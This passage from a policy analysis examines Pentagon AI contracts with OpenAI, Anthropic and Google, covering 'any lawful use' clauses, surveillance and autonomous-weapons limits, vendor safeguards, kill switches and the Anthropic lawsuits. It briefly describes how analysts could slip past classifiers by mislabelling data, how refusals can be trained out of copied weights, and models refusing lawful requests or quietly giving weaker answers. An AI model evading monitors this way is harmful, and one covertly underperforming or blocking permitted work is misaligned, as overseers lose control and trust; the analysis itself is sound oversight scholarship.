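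The Pentagon may already be rewriting the directive's definitions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. A week later Gallego (2026), a senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth with concerns about a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgment. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't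 Need an Overhaul* recommended the more modest step of tightening definitions that people routinely confuse.

The 90 days ended on September 3. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text presumably still applies. *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) reported in late October that Hegseth had announced initiatives to speed up the adoption of drones and AI while Congress was still considering safeguards. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that one of these safeguards, in a draft defence bill, would write the phrase about human judgment into statute.

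The Pentagon may not need a new directive to relax the rules. Hegseth's January memorandum set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements not set by statute, and as written, that authority could cover parts of Directive 3000.09. Outsiders might not hear about such a waiver. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

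### Does OpenAI's contract lock in today's law?

OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to the current standards even if the law is later loosened. If that is correct, the Pentagon could weaken its own directive but could not use OpenAI's models under the weaker version without OpenAI's consent.

A contract can adopt the text of a law as it stood on a certain date or as it stands when someone uses the product. Drafters who want the first usually write something like "as in effect on February 27, 2026", and those who want the second write "as amended". OpenAI's published language uses "applicable law" rather than either phrase, and that term ordinarily means the law that applies at the time.

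The years in the contract also do little to show which version of a law applies. "1947" and "1978" are part of the usual names of the National Security Act and FISA. If those years fixed the version, the contract would apply FISA as Congress passed it in 1978, without later amendments, and nobody seems to want that. thezvi writes that almost all the legal opinions he saw rejected OpenAI's claim, although he sees a case for it in one place, where the contract cites Directive 3000.09 with the date January 25, 2023.

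That date, which looks like a reference to a fixed version, appears in the sentence on verification, validation and testing. The ban on independently directing weapons is in the previous sentence, which mentions only "Department policy" and gives no date. If the Pentagon adopted a directive that required less human involvement, OpenAI could argue that the 2023 testing standards still applied to its models, but it would be much harder to argue that the old rules on human involvement did.

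The March amendment probably protects OpenAI better than any reference to existing law, because it contains a prohibition of its own. A new executive order that encouraged agencies to buy more data would not obviously change a contractual promise not to track Americans with bought data. The Pentagon's best counterargument would rest on the opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws". The unpublished part of the contract might contain a clause that fixes the version of every law it cites. But OpenAI published the passages above as the relevant ones, and they do not support as broad a claim as it made.

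Tying a contract to the law as it stood on a fixed date is not always safer than letting it follow later changes. If Congress passed a stricter surveillance law, the Pentagon would have to obey it whatever the contract's terms, so the fixed date would do no harm. But a fixed date could do harm when the contract refers to testing standards, because methods that were rigorous in 2023 may be badly out of date for the models of 2028. A vendor would want the contract to keep the old standard as a minimum while allowing for a better one.

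### One purchase under four contracts

Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of phone location records on a million Americans from a data broker. It has no warrant, and its lawyers have concluded that it does not need one. The office gives the records to a model and asks for a profile of each person, showing where they sleep, work and worship, which doctors they visit and whom they meet.

Anthropic's ban on the mass surveillance of Americans would forbid this on any ordinary reading. Amodei used almost exactly this example to explain why the company wanted the ban. Some doubt remains because the exact wording is confidential and, as thezvi notes, "domestic mass surveillance" is not a standard term in American law. Anthropic's commercial policy expressly covers the analysis of data that someone else has collected. If the military terms lack a similar definition, the Pentagon could argue that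 any surveillance ended when the broker sold the file.

OpenAI's first wording would probably permit the profiles as long as the office could name a foreign intelligence purpose. The office would argue that data on sale to anyone is not "private information", and that a project with a written purpose and a supervisor is not "unconstrained". The strongest obstacle is the requirement for a defined foreign intelligence purpose. An office hunting for foreign agents near military bases might meet that requirement, but one that picked a million people without a foreign intelligence reason should not. However, if the data is not private information, the Pentagon could argue that this requirement does not apply either.

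The amended wording seems to forbid the project, because the office is acting deliberately, the subjects are US persons, and the clause mentions commercially acquired information. Carson imagined how an "evil" Pentagon general counsel would argue around it. This lawyer would claim that "surveillance" has its technical meaning from FISA, which the clause cites, and that analysing bought data is therefore not surveillance. The lawyer would add that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply watching someone over time, so asking a single question, such as who went to a certain mosque in Tulsa and then booked a trip to New York, is neither.

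This argument works better for Carson's example than for the million profiles. A profile drawn from a year of someone's movements looks a lot like tracking, even if the model produces it in one afternoon. The FISA argument is also weaker than it first appears, because it leaves the reference to commercial data with very little effect, and courts generally prefer a reading that gives every part of a contract some effect. When Carson asked whether the government would read the clause this way, he answered only "maybe." The amendment most likely stops the bulk project but leaves room for many narrower searches of the same database.

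The reported wording of Google's agreement would permit the profiles, because the lawyers have called the project lawful, the sentence on mass surveillance uses only "should not", and Google has no right to veto a lawful operational decision. Google could complain that the Pentagon had ignored what both sides said they wanted. It is unknown whether the classified part of the agreement gives the company stronger recourse.

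In all four cases, technical safeguards could block the office's request, but whether the vendor is entitled to block it depends on the contract.

### The case for the clause

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports Hegseth's position that only the Pentagon can set the rules for its use of AI. A stronger argument for relying on the law is that outside institutions can change and enforce it. Congress can amend a statute, courts can interpret it, and inspectors general can investigate whether officials followed it. A company's usage policy lacks this public oversight. If the law on data the government buys is too loose, a ban in one vendor's contract protects Americans only from that vendor's model, and the agency can run the same records through another.

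Uniform terms are also useful to a customer that uses many models. When Google signed, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, called it a priority to avoid depending on a single vendor, according to Tom's Hardware. A platform might offer an analyst three models from three companies. If each company has its own list of forbidden uses and its own definition of surveillance, the analyst has to know which list applies before typing a question, and the prime contractor has to keep track of all three. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the analyst follows the law and the Pentagon's policies, which the military already trains people to do.

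The strongest practical argument for an "any lawful use" clause is probably the danger that a model will refuse a request in the middle of an operation. NSPM-11 promises the military "full confidence that those tools will be available when they matter most". A permission in a contract does not by itself make a model comply. But thezvi reports that both sides in the Anthropic talks believed that once the contract allowed all lawful use, it would be illegal for the vendor to design safeguards that intentionally refused lawful and otherwise safe requests. He adds that they may be mistaken. If they are right, the clause gives a commander some assurance that a refusal is an error to fix and not the company's policy.

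### The case against it

The Pentagon has not insisted on uniform terms. Seven weeks after Hegseth ordered standard language, it signed a contract with OpenAI that had additional limits, and days later it added a ban on tracking Americans with commercial data. It then reached a deal with Google that reportedly has no binding equivalent, so an analyst who switches between the two companies' models still has to know which contract applies. thezvi writes that use restrictions are ordinary in defence contracts and that the "all lawful use" language is unusual.

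A more serious objection is that the customer writes many of the rules that determine what it can lawfully do. The Pentagon can revise Directive 3000.09 and its manual on intelligence about US persons, and the president can revise Executive Order 12333. Neither can revise the Constitution or statutes, but those cover bought data and autonomous weapons the least. The clause is therefore often only a promise by the Pentagon to follow its own current policy on these two subjects.

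Courts may also get few chances to correct a generous reading of the law. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance statute because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their communications or was about to. Someone whose movements were compiled into a profile on a classified network would have the same trouble proving it. For most uses, the Pentagon's own lawyers would decide what is lawful, and their decision would probably be final.

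The clause also does little to keep a model out of jobs it isn't good enough for. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and using a wildly inaccurate weapon could violate them, but no statute sets a maximum error rate for a language model that recommends targets. Directive 3000.09 requires testing for weapon systems, but not for software that falls outside its definition of one. A vendor that knows its model makes too many mistakes to recommend targets would need a separate contract term to prohibit that use.

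OpenAI's statements show that relying on the word "lawful" is awkward for a vendor. According to thezvi, Altman has said that it is not up to OpenAI to interpret the law, but also that the company would refuse an unconstitutional order even if the Pentagon considered it legal. To keep that promise, OpenAI would have to interpret the Constitution itself before carrying out the order.

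## Who runs the safeguards, and who can see how the model is used

OpenAI could refuse an unconstitutional order only if it knew that someone had typed it into the model. The same problem applies to every limit on use, whether it comes from the vendor or from a statute. Unless the vendor can block requests, or at least read them, the limit works only when officials choose to respect it.

### Four layers of control

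Developers control how people use a model mainly through safety training, real-time classifiers, logs and their own staff. How much control each gives them depends on whose computers run the model. The developer may run it on its own servers, as it does for an ordinary chatbot. A cloud company may host it on a classified network, cut off from the public internet. Or the customer may load it onto a device such as a laptop or a drone, which engineers call "edge" deployment.

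Safety training teaches the model to decline certain requests. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, so the refusals are built in wherever the model runs. The vendor can switch to a retrained model at any time on its own servers. On a classified network, it can offer a new version, but the customer may decide whether to install it. On a device, the customer may hold the weights, and anyone who can copy them can often remove the refusals with a little further training.

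Classifiers are programs, separate from the model, that read a request or an answer and flag or block it. The operator can update one without retraining the model. A vendor that hosts its own model runs the classifiers too. On a classified network, someone with a clearance has to install each update, and whoever administers the servers could in principle send requests around the classifiers. On a device, the classifier uses memory and power that the model also needs, and the device's owner may be able to switch the classifier off.

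The prime contractor that builds the platform can also supply a classifier. Palantir offered Anthropic and OpenAI one that would supposedly block certain applications, according to a leaked memo by Dario Amodei described in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. Amodei thought Palantir had wrongly assumed that Anthropic's problem was unhappy employees who needed placating. A classifier run by the contractor would also leave the developer relying on a firm whose customer is the Pentagon.

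Logs record what users asked and what the model answered. A vendor with access to them can look for patterns over weeks or months. On a classified network, the logs are usually classified too, and the vendor's staff can read them only if the government grants them access. A device running the model may never send its logs anywhere, and a drone built to crash into its target destroys its logs on impact.

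Vendor staff can ask a customer what a puzzling request is for. On the vendor's own service, any employee with the right internal permissions can investigate. On a classified network, the government has to clear and admit each vendor employee, and vendor staff will rarely be near a device in the field.

### The court record on Claude Gov

The best public account of these layers on a classified network is in the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The order relies on sworn declarations from Anthropic that the government did not rebut.

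The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitor only scores prompts for risk, and Anthropic can read neither the prompts nor the scores, so it could not use them to detect misuse by the Pentagon. The order does not say who reviews the scores, but the Pentagon could perhaps use them to catch an analyst who breaks its rules.

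Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. The delivered model does not learn from use, and Anthropic cannot alter it. Changing its behaviour requires training a new model. In a declaration, Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, compared this to serving a cake in a restaurant, where the chef can bake another but cannot change the one already on the table.

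Some trained refusals may survive in Claude Gov, though the order still treats its usage limits as purely contractual.

In an earlier account, from March, thezvi wrote that Claude Gov had classifiers that could refuse requests outright and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. The court record, which differs, deserves more weight, though Anthropic had a reason to describe its control as slight. The government had accused it of being able to sabotage a model in use, and Anthropic replied that it had no such access. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) covers a filing in which the company told the appeals court the same thing. But the government had a strong reason to produce contrary evidence and produced none. The facts that helped Anthropic answer the sabotage charge also show that it had no technical means of enforcing its two bans.

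### OpenAI's safety stack

OpenAI presented its February deal as a remedy for this weakness. It argued that other labs had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. Its own model would run only in the cloud, inside a "safety stack" of training, classifiers and other controls. OpenAI says it runs the stack, has "full discretion" over it and will not supply a model without safety training. Security-cleared OpenAI engineers will help the government, and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop".

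Sam Altman told employees on the day of the deal that if the model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply, according to Fortune (2026). *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) quotes a similar account from Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security partnerships. She said the Pentagon let OpenAI build the model as it wished and refuse whatever it wished, as long as the company did not try to govern military operations through a usage policy.

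If the arrangement works that way, OpenAI has a filter on a classified network that can stop a request, which Anthropic lacked. But the contract language OpenAI has published does not mention a safety stack, classifiers or OpenAI staff, though the unpublished part may cover them. Some details were also unsettled when the company announced them. Days after the deal, Connie LaRossa, OpenAI's policy lead for US national security, said that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated", and The Decoder reports that the parties had set aside three months for open questions, including the technical mechanisms.

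A "cloud" deployment may run on another company's servers rather than OpenAI's own. In March Reuters reported that OpenAI would sell its models to defence and other government agencies through Amazon's cloud unit, for classified and unclassified work, in support of the Pentagon deal. Claude had also reached classified systems through Amazon's cloud. OpenAI's and Anthropic's hosting may therefore be quite similar, and the difference may be whether OpenAI's filters can block requests there and whether its staff can read the results.

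Scientific American reported before the classified deal that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to loosen safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems. Loosening a filter can be sensible, as the trouble at the Centers for Disease Control showed, but it makes OpenAI less distinct from the labs it criticised.

The March amendment, which bans the deliberate tracking of Americans, strengthens OpenAI's right to filter. thezvi argues that the amendment justifies a safety stack built on OpenAI's own reading of the ban. A filter that blocks such tracking would then enforce a term the Pentagon accepted. OpenAI would find it harder to defend refusing some other lawful task, because the contract permits "all lawful purposes".

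### What a classifier can learn from one request

OpenAI claims that its architecture will let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon does not cross the company's red lines. To do that, OpenAI would need to know what the Pentagon is using the model for, even when nothing in a request looks wrong. A filter that sometimes blocks a bad request falls well short of this.

Amodei attacked this point in his memo, written within hours of the OpenAI deal. He argued that a model cannot determine whether a human will check its output or whether the records it processes describe Americans or foreigners. It also cannot determine whether customers consented to share those records or someone bought them "in sketchier ways". Users can often get past a refusal by lying to the model about the data. Amodei judged such safeguards to be "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use.

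Those percentages were the impression of a rival who had just lost the business. Fortune (2026) reported that the memo drew a backlash even from people who broadly sympathised with Anthropic. Amodei apologised for it, but his technical argument is still good.

Suppose an analyst uploads a table of device numbers, times and coordinates, and asks which devices spent the night near one another before visiting a certain building. If the coordinates are in Ohio, a classifier might flag the request. But the analyst could be lawfully looking for a foreign spy in Ohio, and the legal basis would be in a case file the classifier never receives. An analyst who wanted to avoid the flag could replace the coordinates with codes or say that the phones belong to foreigners.

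*Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, offers the best reply. The researcher concedes that no safety stack is perfect, but argues that an imperfect one can still prevent mass surveillance because of the scale involved. If a classifier catches only one forbidden request in a hundred, and a project needs 1,000 requests, the chance that every one gets through is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

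The calculation assumes that each request gives the classifier an independent chance of detection. If a false label at the top of a prompt gets past the classifier once, the same label will probably work a thousand times. An agent could also work through a million records after a single instruction. Scale makes detection easier when a person or program can examine many requests together, because the volume of data and the repeated questions may reveal a project that no single prompt does. OpenAI has not said whether its staff can search the Pentagon's logs in this way, and its claim to verify the limits depends heavily on whether they can.

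The researcher also describes a hypothetical case in which a model's good behavior would not prevent abuse. The leaders of a tax agency staffed by AI agents order audits of their political enemies. Each agent receives one name and a routine task, and may have no way to discover why the leaders chose that name, whereas a human employee might work it out by reading the news at home.

Mulligan argued that technical controls "are often more reliable than contract clauses anyway". That seems right for obviously dangerous requests, such as one for a biological weapon design. The disputed limits depend on where the data came from, whose it is, and whether an officer will really review the answer. A filter is least reliable at enforcing these limits because those facts lie outside the request.

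### Does cloud hosting keep a model out of weapons?

OpenAI says its cloud-only deployment could not power fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on the device. This holds for a drone that must keep flying after an enemy jams its radio link. But the researcher's essay doubts that anyone would have used a large cloud model to direct such a drone, which suggests that the Pentagon gave up little by agreeing to the restriction. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the cloud-only term made no difference, since the models would run in the cloud anyway.

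Much of the work that leads to a strike can happen in the cloud. Glover relays an unnamed source's remarks to The Verge that large cloud-based algorithms do much of the identifying, tracking and analysis for an autonomous weapon. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that cloud networks could run automated decision systems, though they are also easier to control or cut off if something goes wrong. Claude was running on a classified cloud when it reportedly proposed targets in the Iran campaign, so cloud hosting does not keep a model out of targeting.

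A cloud model could even send a target straight to a weapon, as long as the link between them works. OpenAI would have to see the system that receives the model's output to know whether this had happened, because a list of coordinates looks the same from the server whether it goes to a careful officer or to a launcher. The researcher accepts that OpenAI's models may eventually help people select targets, but wants very extensive testing of safety and reliability first.

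### What cleared staff can see and report

OpenAI's cleared staff could matter a great deal, because people can ask questions that a classifier cannot. But the phrase "in the loop" is vague. It might mean that a researcher approves sensitive uses beforehand, reviews a sample afterwards, or only helps tune the software. OpenAI says its researchers will "help improve systems over time", which sounds closest to tuning.

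To see classified information, a person needs both a security clearance at the right level and a reason to see that particular information, and the government decides who has such a reason. The government could therefore run its most sensitive project in a part of the network that OpenAI's engineers may not enter, even if they have clearances.

An engineer who saw a suspicious use could not lawfully describe the classified details to a journalist or to uncleared colleagues. The engineer could report it to a cleared manager with a need to know, to an inspector general or, through the proper channels, to Congress. Federal law protects many employees of defence contractors from retaliation when they report violations of law connected with a contract. That protection may not cover reports of a use that is lawful but breaks OpenAI's terms. OpenAI has not said whether its staff may report suspected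 breaches to the company's leaders, or which leaders could receive the details.

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, foresaw that the Pentagon could lawfully use the model "without OpenAI leadership's knowledge". Biddle reported that Amodei was uncertain about Claude's part in the Iran airstrike, which suggests that this can happen. In her essay, Shoker also worries about secrecy, and observes that the public might never have learned of the National Security Agency's overreach without Edward Snowden. Snowden revealed it by leaking classified files, which a company can't write into a contract as a way to report misuse.

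Proving a breach would be harder still. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violated it, but if the Pentagon denied the violation, the evidence needed to prove it would probably be classified. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when state secrets prevent a court from deciding such a contract claim, the court should generally leave the parties where they were. OpenAI might therefore know that the Pentagon had broken a term but be unable to prove it in court.

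### Google's duty to adjust its filters

Axios, citing The Information, reported that Google's agreement commits the company to adjusting its safety settings when the government asks. Alex Turner, the Google DeepMind researcher who criticised the deal, described the same commitment in a post quoted by Fortune.

This duty might cover only mistaken refusals like those the Centers for Disease Control encountered, or it might also let the Pentagon ask Google to remove any filter that obstructs a lawful task, including one that would catch the bulk profiling of Americans. Google has reportedly given up any right to veto lawful operational decisions, so it would find such a request hard to refuse.

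A filter that the customer can have removed offers little protection against a use the customer has decided on. Filters that the government leaves alone would still help, for instance against an employee who uses the model for private ends. Google might also learn something about what the Pentagon wants to do from a request to change one.

### Safeguards the government cannot inspect

The Pentagon has its own reasonable worry about safeguards that a vendor controls. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, reports how the government's lawyer, James Harlow, explained it at the July hearing. Harlow said a buyer can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specification, but nobody can do that with a frontier AI model. He said Anthropic could train a new policy into the next version without telling the Pentagon, so the Pentagon would have the same doubt about every update.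 He cited the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control as an example.

A user who gets an outright refusal at least knows to try something else. A model that deliberately gave a weaker answer without saying so could do more harm, because an officer might rely on that answer.

Michael Mongan, for Anthropic, replied that every frontier model is opaque and that every developer has privileged access to its own. He added that the government had turned to this theory only after learning that Anthropic could not control a delivered model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon tests each version with prompts resembling its planned uses, and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests would miss a vulnerability.

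That answer is convincing for common refusals. But tests cover only a sample of situations, so a refusal that depends on a rare combination of facts might first appear during an operation, even if nobody at the company intended it. Vendors could reduce this risk by disclosing which requests they train a model to decline and giving notice before they change a filter.

By Harlow's reasoning, OpenAI's arrangement should trouble the Pentagon more than Claude Gov did. Anthropic delivered a fixed model that the Pentagon could test before use. OpenAI says it can update classifiers on a running service at its own discretion, so a request that worked one day might fail the next. Yet the Pentagon reached its deal with OpenAI on the day it moved to exclude Anthropic. The government's explanation is that it no longer trusted Anthropic. OpenAI's discretion may also be narrower in practice than its announcement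 suggests.

The evidence for the three arrangements is uneven. It comes from a court record for Claude Gov, mostly from the company's own statements for OpenAI, and from press reports for Google.

| | Claude Gov | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can prevent a breach | The Pentagon and its contractors; Anthropic only through training before delivery | OpenAI, if its filters recognise the use and the contract lets them block it | Google, unless the government asks it to change the relevant filter |
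| Who can detect a breach | The Pentagon, which controls the use; Anthropic cannot see prompts or risk scores | The Pentagon; OpenAI's cleared staff, as far as their access allows | The Pentagon; Google's access is not public |
| Who can prove a breach | The Pentagon; Anthropic would need a leak, an official inquiry or access through a court | The Pentagon; OpenAI only if it can obtain and use classified records | The Pentagon; Google would also have to show that "should not" created a binding limit |

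## Shutdown, suspension and termination rights

If OpenAI's engineers caught an analyst compiling profiles of Americans, the company would still need a way to stop the analyst. People arguing about the Pentagon's contracts call almost any such power a "kill switch". Strictly, the term means a technical ability to disable a delivered product remotely. People also use the term for a company's refusal to supply an upgrade, although that doesn't disable the existing product.

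The five ways to cut off a model differ greatly in who can use them and how soon anyone would notice.

| Cut-off | Who holds it | How fast it works | What it can protect against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote disabling of a delivered model | The vendor, if it built in a way to do so | Seconds, if a signal can get through | Misuse or malfunction of copies outside the vendor's premises |
| Suspension of a hosted service | Whoever runs the servers | Minutes | Misuse or malfunction on that service |
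| Refusal to supply the next version | The developer | Months, as the old version falls behind | Future uses that need a better model |
| The vendor's right to end the contract | The company that signed it | Weeks to years, depending on notice and disputes | Being tied to a customer that breaks the terms |
| The government's right to stop use or end the contract | The agency | Hours to stop use, months to replace the model | Malfunction or an unreliable supplier, but not misuse the agency wants |

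To disable a product remotely, the vendor must build in a way to do so beforehand. This might be a hidden command, which wouldn't work on a network that outside signals cannot reach, or a licence file that expires unless the vendor renews it, which would work even on a laptop with no connection. A buyer that only asks whether the vendor can "access" the model could miss the expiring licence.

A developer that hosts its own model can revoke a customer's credentials in minutes. If a cloud company hosts the model, the developer has to ask that company to do it. A government can also order a suspension. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a letter that Anthropic received from the Commerce Department on June 12. The department cited national security and told the company to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the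 United States.

Ending a contract removes the customer's right to use the model, but it doesn't delete a copy from the customer's servers. If a federal agency kept running the copy without a licence, the vendor would have trouble getting a court to stop it, because federal law generally limits a copyright owner to a claim for money against the government.

Agencies can quickly stop using a model they don't depend on. On February 27, 2026, the day President Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic, the government's personnel office blocked Claude and the General Services Administration suspended it on a shared AI platform, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Treasury had removed Claude from its systems by the end of the following week. The Pentagon, which relied on Claude much more, gave its offices 180 days to stop using it.

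### Who may walk away from a federal contract

US procurement law gives agencies much broader rights than vendors to end a contract. An agency may terminate for its own convenience even if the vendor has done nothing wrong. Under the standard clause for commercial purchases, the agency then pays for the share of the work already done and for reasonable costs caused by the termination, but not for the profit the vendor expected on the rest. Courts rarely interfere unless the agency acted in bad faith. Agencies can also order a temporary halt. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, did so when it issued stop-work orders to Anthropic.

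The vendor has no matching right and generally has to "proceed diligently with performance" until a dispute is finally resolved. If it thinks an agency has broken a usage limit, it files a claim with the contracting officer, who works for that agency. It can appeal the decision to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. The process may take years, and the vendor is supposed to keep the service running throughout.

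For commercial purchases, clause 52.212-4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) contains both the duty to keep performing and the termination rules. In most other FAR contracts, the duty to keep performing is in 52.233-1 and the termination rules are in the 52.249 series. The government rewrote the FAR in 2025, and these clauses appear to have kept their numbers. A contract signed before the rewrite normally keeps the older text unless the parties amend it.

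The standard duty to keep performing covers only disputes "arising under" a contract, where one of its clauses provides the relief the vendor wants. Procurement lawyers distinguish these from disputes merely "relating to" the contract, which the standard duty doesn't cover. If a contract bans domestic surveillance but specifies no remedy if the agency does it anyway, the vendor could argue that the dispute only relates to the contract and that a serious breach entitles it to stop work. An alternate version of 52.233-1 covers both kinds of dispute, and Pentagon contracting officers can choose it when they think an interruption would be unacceptable.

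GSA's 2018 rule on software licences barred a supplier from revoking or suspending the government's rights unless the contract allowed it. A supplier that suspected a breach was required to file a claim and continue performing. Anthropic's commercial policy lets the company suspend a customer on suspicion alone, but that provision would probably have little force in a purchase governed by GSA's rule.

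Much of Anthropic's classified work went through a prime contractor. The FAR duty binds that contractor, and whether Anthropic must also keep supplying the model depends on the unpublished agreement between the two companies. Prime contractors have a strong reason to pass the duty down, since otherwise they could owe the Pentagon a service they can no longer buy.

### OpenAI's right to terminate

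OpenAI has said it could terminate its contract if the government broke it, "as with any contract", but a company's right to terminate a federal contract depends on the type of agreement. If the FAR governs the deal, the company may have to keep working while it pursues a claim. If the deal is an other transaction agreement, like the one OpenAI signed in 2025, the company could have negotiated a right to terminate, but the contract language OpenAI has published contains no termination clause.

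Stopping work would also be risky for OpenAI. If a court later found the Pentagon's breach minor or unproven, OpenAI would be in default, and the government could terminate for cause and seek the extra cost of a replacement. A cautious general counsel would hesitate to take that risk over one ambiguous project, particularly when the evidence is classified.

OpenAI probably gets more protection from its control over filters, if the contract supports that control as firmly as the company says. Blocking a forbidden request would then count as performing the contract, so OpenAI could refuse requests to profile Americans and keep answering other users.

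### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

In a memorandum for the Pentagon dated March 2, 2026, Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could "disable its technology" or change the model's behaviour during combat if the company felt its limits had been crossed. He also described a risk of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. On March 17 he told the district court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

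Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it could not access or change a model after delivery. This evidence also countered the warning about drift, because an unchanged model cannot deteriorate as its maker collects new data. The memorandum did not explain how, technically, Anthropic could interfere. The Pentagon had audited its existing Anthropic software for malicious intrusions, and the government did not claim to have found any.

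The government then changed its argument. Michael's next declaration, dated March 24, no longer mentioned a shutdown and discussed only the risk from updates. By summary judgment, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that they feared a "poisoned" new version. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took this as a concession that the fear of interference during an operation was "entirely unfounded". It added that Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if the Pentagon had raised it before acting.

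The government's kill switch argument lasted longer in the other lawsuit. Courthouse News reported that the judges at the appeals court's hearing in May seemed critical of the government's reasoning that Anthropic had an "operational veto" through a "remote kill switch".

The evidence on Claude Gov shows only that Anthropic itself could not turn the model off. The Pentagon could stop using it, and whoever ran the servers could presumably shut them down. The evidence also doesn't apply to the ordinary commercial service used by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Anthropic can suspend under its policy.

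### Updates, and systems "trapped in amber"

The appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of Claude without needing to find that Anthropic had a switch to disable it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's response to Anthropic's denial that it had one. The court reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

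The opening of the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) shows why the court thought training mattered. It describes the tasks Anthropic has disabled, such as making biological weapons, and the "constitution", a set of principles the company trains Claude to follow. Anthropic admitted building in restrictions, and the court noted that "on more than one occasion" they had stopped Claude from doing work government users requested. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design so as to deny its function. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, so restrictions Anthropic adds openly and with good intentions can still count.

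The district court applied a narrower law about sabotage by an "adversary". It considered future versions too, but saw no emergency because the Pentagon decides when to install them. It also noted that many defence suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in an update. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the district court's conclusions under that law. The two courts' accounts of the technology are therefore compatible, and much of their disagreement is about what the Pentagon was entitled to worry about.

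Hegseth's January strategy called for the Pentagon to have the latest models running within 30 days of their public release. Under that policy, the Pentagon cannot treat its current model as permanent, so the company that trains the next one has leverage.

That leverage works slowly, though. If Anthropic trained a new restriction into its next model, the Pentagon could test that model, reject it and keep using the old one. It would miss an improvement, but no operation would be interrupted. The harder problem is still the rare refusal that testing misses, and a 30-day deadline makes such a miss more likely by leaving less time to test.

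The majority also described a more specific fear than sabotage. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to block functions the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized and necessary". Even if both sides acted in good faith, they could disagree about what their contract allows, and the developer could settle the question by training the model to follow its own interpretation.

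In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" to mean deliberately subversive and deceptive conduct, which would not include "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on use. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant the request.

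### What a switch could prevent

A cut-off can be useful against both malfunction and misuse, but it has to work differently in each case.

Suppose an AI agent with access to a supply system starts cancelling orders that it was only supposed to check. Someone has to stop it within seconds, and the person operating it is best placed to do so. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, long before the dispute, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour.

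The vendor may learn of some malfunctions before the military does. If thousands of companies use a model that gives dangerously wrong answers in some situations, they may report the problem to its developer before any soldier encounters it. The developer can't withdraw the model from a classified network, so it needs someone to notify and a customer with a duty to respond. Aviation offers a reasonable pattern. A manufacturer that discovers a fault reports it, and the regulator or the air force decides whether to ground the aircraft.

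Misuse is harder to stop because the person operating the system may be the one misusing it. A supervisor can cut off an analyst who is spying on a former spouse. But if the agency's leaders ordered the surveillance, nobody inside has much reason to shut the system off, and only someone outside their control could be expected to. This is the main argument for giving the vendor the right to shut it off, but the Pentagon objects most to vendors using the right in this way.

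### What could go wrong with it

The most obvious danger is that a vendor could cut off service during an operation. A unit that has planned a rescue around a model's analysis can't change suppliers halfway through. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which opposes vendor control for this reason, accepts that a company may decline the government's business. Unlike a suspension mid-operation, a refusal in advance gives the government time to find an alternative.

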